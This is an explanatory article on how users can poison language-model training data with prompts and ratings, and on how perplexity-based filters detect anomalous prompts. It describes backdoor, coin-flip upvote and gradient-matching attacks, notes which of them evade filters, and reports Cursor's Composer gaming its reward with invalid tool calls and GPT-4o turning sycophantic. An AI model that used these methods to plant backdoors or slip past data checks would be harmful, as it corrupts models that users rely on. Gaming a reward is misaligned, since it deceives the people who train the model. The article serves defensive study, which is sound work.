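# Detecting anomalous or optimised prompts in user-generated training data

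## How user prompts become training data

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. A company trains it by running it on examples and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, so that similar text becomes more likely. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant, and some of the data for these rounds comes from the assistant's users. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists several sources of training data for Claude, including public web text, licensed datasets, material from crowd workers, and chats that users have agreed to share.

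A hostile user with no access to a company's computers can still choose what to type and what to upvote, hoping that the next version of the model learns from it. This is a form of poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One defence is to filter the training pool, the set of user prompts (with any responses and ratings) from which a company draws its training examples. How well a filter can work depends partly on which parts of an example the attacker controls, which varies with the training method.

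### From the chat window to a weight update

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a linen shirt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the response is complete. The user may click a thumbs-up. The company stores the conversation and can use it for training if its terms and the user's settings allow.

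Before using shared chats for training, Anthropic detaches them from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. This protects privacy but can make attacks harder to detect, because a group of unusual prompts is more suspicious when they all come from one account than when their sources are unknown. A filter that runs after the IDs are detached would need some other record to identify prompts from the same account.

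The training program then computes a loss for the example, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the company wants. It also computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program then adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. This adjustment is called a weight update, and training consists of many such updates.

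The training method determines who supplies the text behind the update. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a given response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage as training on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Google does something similar with real chats. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers judge Gemini's responses and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later answers. In both cases, an outside user supplies at most the prompt.

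Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which responses are better, including users' upvotes and downvotes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write each example as a triple $(x, y, f)$ of prompt, response and feedback. An ordinary user chooses $x$ and $f$, while $y$ always comes from the model. Two common methods use such data. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a thumb up or down on a single response, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Both work on the same quantity,

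$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model. KTO pushes $r_\theta$ up for liked responses and down for disliked ones. DPO widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one.

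In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage may reuse the user's original prompt, but it does not use the response the user saw. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, from a second model trained to predict human judgements, or from users' reactions. Reinforcement learning overlaps with preference tuning, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of both.

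| Method | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the response | Who rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | User or company | Paid writer, reviewer or existing model | Nobody, though someone chose the response as good |
| Preference tuning on user feedback | User | The model, during the chat | User |
| Reinforcement learning | User or company | The model, usually afresh in training | A reward signal, which may draw on users' reactions |

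The coding company Cursor runs an unusually short version of this loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so any filter on the incoming data would have to run within that time.

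Filtering out bad examples can teach a model to produce them. Cursor reports that it at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

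### Why the prompt matters when the model learns only the response

Training code for assistants commonly computes the loss on the response tokens alone. For supervised fine-tuning the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with one term for each response token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the response tokens before it. No term rewards the model for predicting the prompt. One might conclude that a strange prompt does no harm so long as the response is fine.

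But the prompt $x$ appears in every term as the condition under which the model learns the response, so training on the same response teaches the model different things depending on the prompt. For example, "I don't know" is a good answer to a question about a stranger's password but a bad answer to a question about two plus two.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives direct evidence that training prompts affect how a model generalises. Its experiments used narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more widely. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, without changing the responses, almost completely removed the wider misbehaviour when the instruction was absent at test time. The model still learned the narrow behaviour. This matters for the design of prompt filters,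 because an instruction that most content filters would flag made the training data safer.

What a model learns from one prompt also carries over to others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Hillel and colleagues rely on this effect. If a user's prompt contains a question along with other text, and the user upvotes a false answer, training can make that answer more likely when the question is later asked by itself.

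In reinforcement learning the prompt does a further job: it decides which responses turn up to be scored at all. Take a prompt to which the model gives response A with probability $p$, and let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then $p$. If $z$ is the model's internal score for A against the alternatives, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope that drives learning is

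$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is close to zero when the model almost never gives A and when it almost always does, and it peaks at $p = 1/2$. A user who can't write the response can therefore still influence how strongly the model learns it, by choosing a prompt that sometimes produces it. Hillel and colleagues find the same condition for preference tuning, and ordinary readable sentences can meet it.

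### Which companies train on conversations

OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can switch this off, and temporary chats are not used for training. By default, OpenAI also excludes its business, education and healthcare workspaces and traffic through its API, the interface that outside software uses. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can train on consumer chats if users have allowed it or otherwise opted in. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses. Anthropic introduced the choice to allow training in August 2025 with *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which excluded its commercial services. Google trains generative models on Gemini chats while the Keep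 activity setting is on.

Rating a response can put a user's chats into the training data at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even if the user has opted out of training. If a user rates a ChatGPT response, the entire conversation may be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic likewise stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. When Keep activity is off, feedback to Google can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. An attacker can therefore use ratings to submit prompts for possible training without special permission.

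Other services appear to do much the same. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Such terms allow companies to train on chats, but most eligible chats may never reach a training run. Some user data does reach internal training and testing systems. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images OpenAI's agents leaked from these systems in 2026 came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out.

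### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented one case in which users' ratings helped make a deployed model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

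The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The case is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to a visible change in a widely used product, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed.

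The problem came from the combined effect of many presumably sincere clicks, not from an attack. A filter that inspected examples one at a time would have had no reason to flag any of them. The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trial with a small group of users looked good, and the company launched the model even though a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

### Optimised prompts

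Filters for hostile prompts were developed largely in response to a different problem, the jailbreak, in which a prompt gets a finished model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed how to automate this with a method now usually called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG produces optimised prompts, which are prompts, or parts of prompts, found by an automated search for text that has a chosen effect on a model.

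GCG uses gradients to change the prompt while keeping the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It uses the gradients to estimate which token replacements would make a desired response more likely, tries a random selection of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats the process.

A search for a suffix that makes a chatbot begin every answer with "Ahoy" might start from "What is the capital of Peru?" followed by a row of exclamation marks, and end with "What is the capital of Peru? mast}} tilde Sir;( describing ++harbour". (This string is invented and does nothing.) The result is gibberish because the search does not select for readable text. The search also takes a lot of compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used an attack that optimised a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, with at most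 513,000 model evaluations.

Optimised jailbreak prompts could reach a training pool because people try them on chatbots and companies keep the logs. An attacker might also submit one in order to upvote the response. Finding text that causes harm only after a model trains on it is harder for an attacker, who would have to predict the effect of a training run that someone else controls. Results on jailbreak prompts therefore apply only partly to training data.

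### What a filter might look for

Unnatural text, harmful text and text that changes the model for the worse are easy to confuse, and a filter built for one may be useless for another. Jain and colleagues showed this with jailbreak prompts. They tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and set the threshold so that every plainly worded request in a collection of harmful ones would pass. The filters caught nearly all the jailbreak suffixes generated by GCG, but also flagged roughly one in ten ordinary, harmless instructions. The filters were detecting unusual text, which includes plenty of legitimate text such as error logs and half-finished code.

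Harmful text can be useful in training. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples of them, so a filter that removed all of these examples could make the model worse at refusing.

Damaging examples may look natural and contain nothing openly harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses datasets with such examples to study emergent misalignment. In one dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In another, a user asks for help with a short script and gets code that checks web addresses too loosely. Both prompts are ordinary, and anything wrong is in the responses, so a filter that checks only prompts would miss it.

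Measuring any filter takes two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of malicious examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. With invented numbers:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious examples | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| 10,000 clean examples | 500 (false positives) | 9,500 (true negatives) |

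Although this filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, most of the examples it flags are clean, because clean examples are much more common.

Three types of filter have received most of the attention. Perplexity filters use a language model to test whether a text reads naturally. Outlier detection compares each example with the rest of the pool and flags the unusual ones. Influence methods trace a trained model's behaviour back to the training examples that contributed most to it. Only influence methods are designed to estimate an example's effect on the model, while the other two mostly use strangeness as a proxy for that effect.

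## How users can poison a model with prompts and ratings

In most research on poisoning, the attacker has more power than an ordinary chatbot user, who chooses the prompt and the rating but not the response. In some experiments the attacker publishes web pages that end up in the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered mostly from the internet. In others the attacker writes whole training examples, including the responses. These attackers can write examples of the behaviour they want the model to learn, whereas a user has to get the model to produce that behaviour itself.

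Many of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in any test that leaves out the trigger, so a company could release it without noticing anything wrong.

### Annotators who mislabel feedback

Early work on poisoned feedback looked at paid annotators, who have slightly more power than users. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues also assume an annotator who manipulates rankings.

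In RLHF, the company uses these judgements to train a reward model, then uses the reward model's scores to train the chat model. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public Anthropic preference dataset, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Mislabelling 0.5% of the examples (212) cut its accuracy at recognising the harmless response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on other prompts stayed the same. The chat model was much more robust, and the backdoor appeared in it only when about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 examples) was mislabelled. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree. The attacker also cannot control how the reward model scores the new responses that the chat model writes during reinforcement learning.

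At the time, this made RLHF look fairly safe, since few attackers could control 5% of a company's annotations. But the experiment used conversations other people had already collected, so the attacker couldn't choose prompts to suit the model. Rando and Tramèr also warned that checking the data would get harder if companies automatically trained on feedback from millions of chat users. A filter also couldn't find this attack by looking for harmful requests, because such data is supposed to contain them.

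### Poisoning with prompts alone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, studied a weaker attacker, a user who only submits prompts. The company training the model uses these prompts in reinforcement learning, with a reward model the attacker has not tampered with. Reward models sometimes mistakenly give toxic responses high scores. The attacker looks for prompts that contain a chosen trigger, such as a politician's name, and lead to toxic responses that the reward model scores highly. Training on these prompts then teaches the model to give toxic responses when the trigger appears.

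Chen and colleagues found such prompts in two ways. They ran existing sentences through GPT-2, a small public model, and selected those whose responses scored high on both toxicity and reward. They also took a toxic sentence and used a search based on GCG to find a prefix that makes a model repeat it. The attacker runs this search on a public model and hopes that the prompts also work on the company's model.

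They tested both on a LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, poisoning 1% of the training prompts. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the model's responses:

| Training prompts | Toxicity without the trigger | Toxicity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% selected sentences | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| 1% with optimised prefixes | 0.078 | 0.254 |

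The trigger made responses more than three times as toxic with optimised prefixes, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as "up to two times higher". Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. A company that trains on millions of chats would be a harder target if the attacker needed to supply 1% of the data.

Chen and colleagues' paper is reasonable evidence that prompts alone can shift a model's behaviour, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how far. More poison did not reliably make the model more toxic. With 5% of the prompts poisoned, the optimised prefixes gave a score of only 0.179 with the trigger. In two of six comparisons on smaller models, random sentences containing the trigger produced at least as much toxicity as the optimised prompts. The reward models were small classifiers of toxicity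 or sentiment, and Chen and colleagues expect commercial chatbots to refuse many of the prompts.

Chen and colleagues measured perplexity only on the trained models' responses and did not test a filter on the prompts. Many of the selected prompts are fragments of ordinary web text, which would probably pass a test for unnatural writing. Some of the optimised prompts contain out-of-place words and runs of exclamation marks, so a filter would be more likely to catch those. As a defence, they propose filtering the responses instead. The company would have several reward models check each high-scoring response and would drop any that at least one of them classed as toxic.

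### Adding a dishonest rating

A user who can both write prompts and rate responses can poison a model without finding mistakes in a reward model. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the user prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the response when the model chooses the false one.

One example is the "wag", an animal that does not exist. A model asked about wags will normally answer that it knows of no such animal, which leaves the attacker with nothing to upvote. The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin, then describe the wag as an African jungle animal if it lands heads or say that no such species exists if it lands tails. A stronger version adds the question "What is a Wag?" at the end, so that the model connects the upvoted answer with the question.

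The coin flip brings the probability of the false answer close to 50%, where training has the strongest effect. When Hillel and colleagues tested this on real models, GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model in their main experiments, included it in 68% of its responses.

For the main experiments they trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated responses. They then tested the model without the coin-flip instructions, both with two-option multiple-choice questions and with open-ended ones:

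| What the attacker planted | Attacker's option chosen in multiple choice | Attacker's content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about fictional animals | Rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with the question added | Model kept its original answers |
| Fake financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The insecure code turned off the check of a website's security certificate, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. This is the most worrying result, because people ask coding assistants for whole scripts and may not notice one bad setting. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better with insecure code than with false facts because the model could already write the code both ways, so the attack only had to make the insecure version more likely.

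The multiple-choice results show a weaker effect than the rise from 5% to 51% suggests. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model went from rejecting the false claim to choosing it about as often as chance. The rate for fake news started at 34% because small models are already uncertain about financial events.

False facts mostly did not appear in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples with as much as 40% poison, and the model still gave the answers it had learned in pretraining. False content appeared only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. When they instead put the false answers directly into the training data as responses to plain questions, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The model can therefore learn false facts from preference tuning, but it is hard for a user to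 make those facts carry over from a coin-flip prompt to a plain question.

The effects were also small under DPO, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced on the same data. Hillel and colleagues nonetheless call the DPO results comparable to KTO's.

The results may not fully carry over to a live chat service, because the experiment only simulated a hostile user, with a script that assembled the poisoned examples and their ratings. A company may also have safeguards that the experiment did not include. But the poisoned models scored about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge, so routine capability tests would probably not reveal the attack.

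All the attack prompts are in plain English, with no gibberish or unusual trigger, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag them. A company could search for requests to flip a coin, but Hillel and colleagues also used other wordings, such as picking a random bit or playing a game. Many honest users also ask chatbots to choose something at random. The example is harmful because the user upvotes an answer they know to be false.

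### How many examples an attacker needs

Several experiments suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples can often affect a model despite honest feedback from millions of users, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 fake-news examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while the clean ones push in unrelated directions and so do not cancel the effect.

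Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

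The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. It worked on the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, even though those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens and it saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on user chats. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and adding clean data made little difference. However, the attacker in this experiment wrote the responses, which a chatbot user can't do.

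Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behaviour in models with up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every model they tried. With 50,000, or 0.01% of the data, the largest agent produced the command for only 0.8% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

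Several differences help to explain the gap:

- **The behaviour.** Any gibberish counted as success for Souly and colleagues. The agent had to produce a working command with one particular web address.
- **The format.** Souly and colleagues tested their models on text much like the poisoned documents, in which the trigger comes just before the gibberish. The agent had to act on the trigger in a chat format that the poison never used.
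- **Later training.** Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. The agent's backdoor had to survive three more stages of clean training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened it.

The type of trigger also mattered. The 0.8% result used a rare string of punctuation placed inside an unrelated task. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this kind of trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. When the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the figure was 92.7%. Part of the difference may be because the prompts with file paths were requests for help setting up software, where downloading a script is fairly natural.

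The 0.8% figure also comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between such runs. The same number of documents gave 20.8% in a smaller model trained on less clean text. In the larger model, 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, slightly more than 50,000 did. These results are too variable to establish an exact threshold, but they show that a few hundred documents are not always enough.

Companies use chats late in training, so an attacker who poisons them has an advantage over one who poisons web pages, because there is usually less clean training afterwards to weaken the effect. The fine-tuning results are therefore probably a better guide to the risk than the agent results. However, Rando and Tramèr found that the share of poisoned data did matter in RLHF. The attack worked less well with two passes over data that was 3% poisoned than with one pass over data that was 5% poisoned.

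If the number of examples is what counts, one can work out how much a filter raises the cost of an attack. Suppose the attacker needs $k$ poisoned examples to reach training and the filter has a true positive rate of $t$. The attacker then has to submit about

$$\frac{k}{1-t}$$

examples. With $k = 250$, a filter that catches 90% of the poison raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. The second figure might be too many for one person with a few accounts, but not for an organised group with software to send the prompts. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same kind of example. Someone who learns what gets through can do much better.

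Hu and colleagues give another reason to expect filters to miss poisoned documents. Some of their documents imitated a conversation in which the agent sees the trigger and runs the command. Others described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a programmer's note about a routine fix. The prose worked far better, with a success rate of 92.7% against 3.2% for the conversations when the trigger was a file path. The more effective documents were therefore also the ones that looked normal.

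### Poison that imitates another example's gradient

Some attacks, such as gradient matching, do produce strange text. In gradient matching, the attacker optimises a piece of text so that training on it changes the model in the same way as training on a different, hidden example. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used this method to plant a secret prompt and response that appear nowhere in the training data, so that the owner of a dataset could find out whether someone had trained a model on it.

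The method starts from the secret prompt $x_s$ and secret response $y_s$. The attacker uses a similar model to compute the gradient that training on this pair would produce, and then searches for a poison text $x_p$ whose own gradient points the same way:

$$\max_{x_p} \; \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x_s),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_p)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Because training moves the weights along the gradient, training on $x_p$ changes the model roughly as training on the secret pair would. A filter that searched the data for the secret prompt or response would not find either one.

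Bouaziz and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. In the largest model, the secret tokens appeared among the top predictions so often that the probability of this happening by chance was below $10^{-55}$. Checking the top predictions is a sensitive way to detect that a model has trained on the data, but the secret tokens can appear there without the model writing the secret response by itself.

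The search optimises only the match between gradients, so the poison reads as a jumble of word fragments, names and stray punctuation. NVIDIA's quality classifier for training text labelled every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a quality classifier or a perplexity filter would easily remove the poison. The classifier result supports this, although they do not report how much clean text the classifier would also remove. The evidence for a perplexity filter is weaker. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but no figure for clean text, so readers cannot tell whether a threshold would separate the two.

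A chatbot user would also find gradient matching hard. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Their poison also relies on pretraining, which teaches the model to predict every token. If a company trains only on the response, the attacker would have to find a prompt that leads the model to write a response with the right gradient, which is much harder.

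### What a filter has to find

The attacks leave their signs in different parts of the training data:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | How the poison reads | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompt and preference label | Harmful requests with an added word | The harmful response has the better label |
| Chen and colleagues, selected prompts | Prompt | Fragments of web text | A toxic response has a high reward |
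| Chen and colleagues, optimised prompts | Prompt | Toxic sentences with odd prefixes | The prefix, or a toxic response with a high reward |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompt and rating | Plain requests to choose at random | A false or insecure answer has an upvote |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | Whole document | Normal text followed by random tokens | The random tokens |
| Hu and colleagues, prose version | Whole document | Technical notes and forum answers | Many documents recommend the same command |
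| Bouaziz and colleagues | Whole document | Word fragments | The text itself |

A filter for unnatural writing has a fair chance of catching random tokens, odd prefixes and gradient-matched text. It would probably miss the attack best suited to an ordinary user, in which the user makes a normal request, the model complies, and the user upvotes the response with a single click. To catch this attack, a filter would have to judge whether the response deserved the upvote. An automatic security check might be enough for insecure code, but for a false claim about the news, the company would need to know what really happened.

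## How perplexity filters work and what they catch

A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model and flags the prompts whose tokens the model predicts least well. This makes it well suited to catching gibberish such as GCG's output. The filter needs no examples of past attacks, and it can score each prompt independently of the rest of the training pool.

For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

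$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. It is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less likely. The formula averages the surprisals and then undoes the logarithm. With a perplexity of 20, the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

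### A worked example

Take the prompt "Why is my soup salty?" with a piece of gibberish after it. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| my | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| soup | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| salty | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| ? | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| mast | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| }} | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| tilde | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| Sir | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

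The first six surprisals add up to 18.20, which gives the question alone a perplexity of $\exp(18.20/6) \approx 21$. All ten add up to 59.64, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of $\exp(59.64/10) \approx 389$. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the question alone but flag it with the suffix attached.

The word "soup" has a surprisal of nearly 7 even though nothing is wrong with it, because the question could have been about almost anything. Such tokens are common in ordinary text, but gibberish has many of them in a row.

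### Short suffixes in long prompts

The average in the formula lets a long prompt hide a short suffix. Suppose a user pastes in a 290-token email whose tokens have an average surprisal of 3, a perplexity of about 20. Someone then adds a 10-token suffix with an average surprisal of 10. The new average is

$$\frac{290 \times 3 + 10 \times 10}{300} \approx 3.23,$$

and the perplexity has risen only from 20 to 25. No usable threshold separates those two numbers, since plenty of clean prompts score above 25.

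Windowed perplexity solves this by splitting the prompt into short windows, computing the perplexity of each and using the highest as the score. A 10-token window that contains exactly the suffix has a perplexity of about 22,000. If the suffix is split evenly across two windows, each has an average surprisal of 6.5 and a perplexity of about 665, which still stands out.

If one high-scoring window is enough to flag a prompt, long clean prompts are more likely to be flagged than short ones. Suppose one clean window in a thousand scores above the threshold, and windows are independent of each other. A 300-token prompt with 30 windows has a 3% chance of a false alarm, while a 10,000-token document with 1,000 windows has a 63% chance. A company that collects long documents or code would therefore need to set a higher threshold for long prompts or remove only the suspicious passage.

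*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a coarser version to detect poisoned documents among those a model looks up when it answers a question. It splits each text in two and measures the difference between the perplexities of the halves, on the theory that clean writing is about equally predictable throughout. Text that is gibberish from start to finish could pass that test, so the method also checks the higher of the two perplexities.

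### Choosing the scoring model, window and threshold

The scoring model determines which text counts as surprising. Many researchers use GPT-2, which is free and needs little compute but was trained mostly on web pages. For source code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced it with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on code. Perplexities from different models are not comparable, partly because the models split text into different tokens, so a company that changes its scoring model has to set the threshold again.

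A prompt's perplexity also depends on what the model reads before it. "And with oat milk?" is unusual as an opening message but normal after a question about pancakes. Scoring each message together with the preceding conversation should therefore remove some false alarms.

A window much longer than the suffix dilutes it with clean text, while a very short one reacts to single rare words. Jain and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 20 tokens on suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and found that 10 worked best on average. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, got their best results with a 20-token window. The defender has to choose a length without knowing how long the attacker's text will be, but a filter can use several lengths at once.

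The threshold is calibrated by running the filter on text known to be clean. It can be set to the highest score in this calibration set, which produces no false alarms on that set but makes the threshold depend on a single unusual example. Alternatively, the developer can choose a false positive rate, such as 1%, and use the score that 1% of the clean examples exceed. The real rate will be close to 1% only if the calibration set resembles the prompts being filtered. A company filtering a training pool can meet this condition by calibrating on the pool itself, provided that poisoned prompts are rare enough not to shift the threshold.

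Computing the score costs little. Shi and colleagues point out that a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt.

### Deleting one word at a time

A single trigger word in a normal sentence may not raise the perplexity enough to cross a threshold. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a more sensitive test, which deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more natural. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, that word's suspicion score is

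$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION scores each word by how much the perplexity falls when that word is deleted, and removes every word that scores above a threshold. For example, "Why is my cf soup salty?" contains the meaningless "cf", the kind of trigger that early backdoor attacks used. If the perplexity is 88 with "cf" and 21 without it, "cf" scores 67. Deleting "my" would change the perplexity little.

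Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean inputs to small, already trained text classifiers that contained backdoors, rather than to filter training data. ONION reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point.

ONION was less accurate on individual words. On movie reviews with one rare trigger word each, it found 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed from those reviews were triggers. Most of the others were rare words. "Soccer" scored 86.90 in one clean review, slightly above the 86.88 of the trigger "mb" in a poisoned one. Losing "soccer" hardly matters to a program that decides whether a review is positive. It would matter more in a training pool, because the model would learn from the damaged sentences. Instead of deleting words, a company could use each prompt's highest word score to decide which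 prompts to inspect.

ONION struggles when no single word is out of place. An attack that inserted a complete, natural sentence as its trigger still succeeded on 65% to 77% of movie reviews after ONION had cleaned them. *BadPre* (2021) defeated ONION by placing two trigger words side by side, because ONION usually removed only one. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the emotional tone of the whole instruction, so there is no word to delete. The backdoor worked in 93% to 97% of tests when 1% of a fine-tuning set was poisoned this way.

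Deletion is also slower than computing a plain perplexity score. A 300-word prompt takes 301 runs of the scoring model, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. A company with millions of prompts might use deletion only on those that a faster filter had already flagged.

### The first tests on GCG prompts

Later papers on perplexity filters usually cite results from Jain and colleagues, who tested the filters on jailbreak prompts, not training data. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of such requests in plain English, and added 20-token suffixes made by GCG. They scored the prompts with each of five open chat models, which had 6 or 7 billion parameters, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, or of any 10-token window in those requests.

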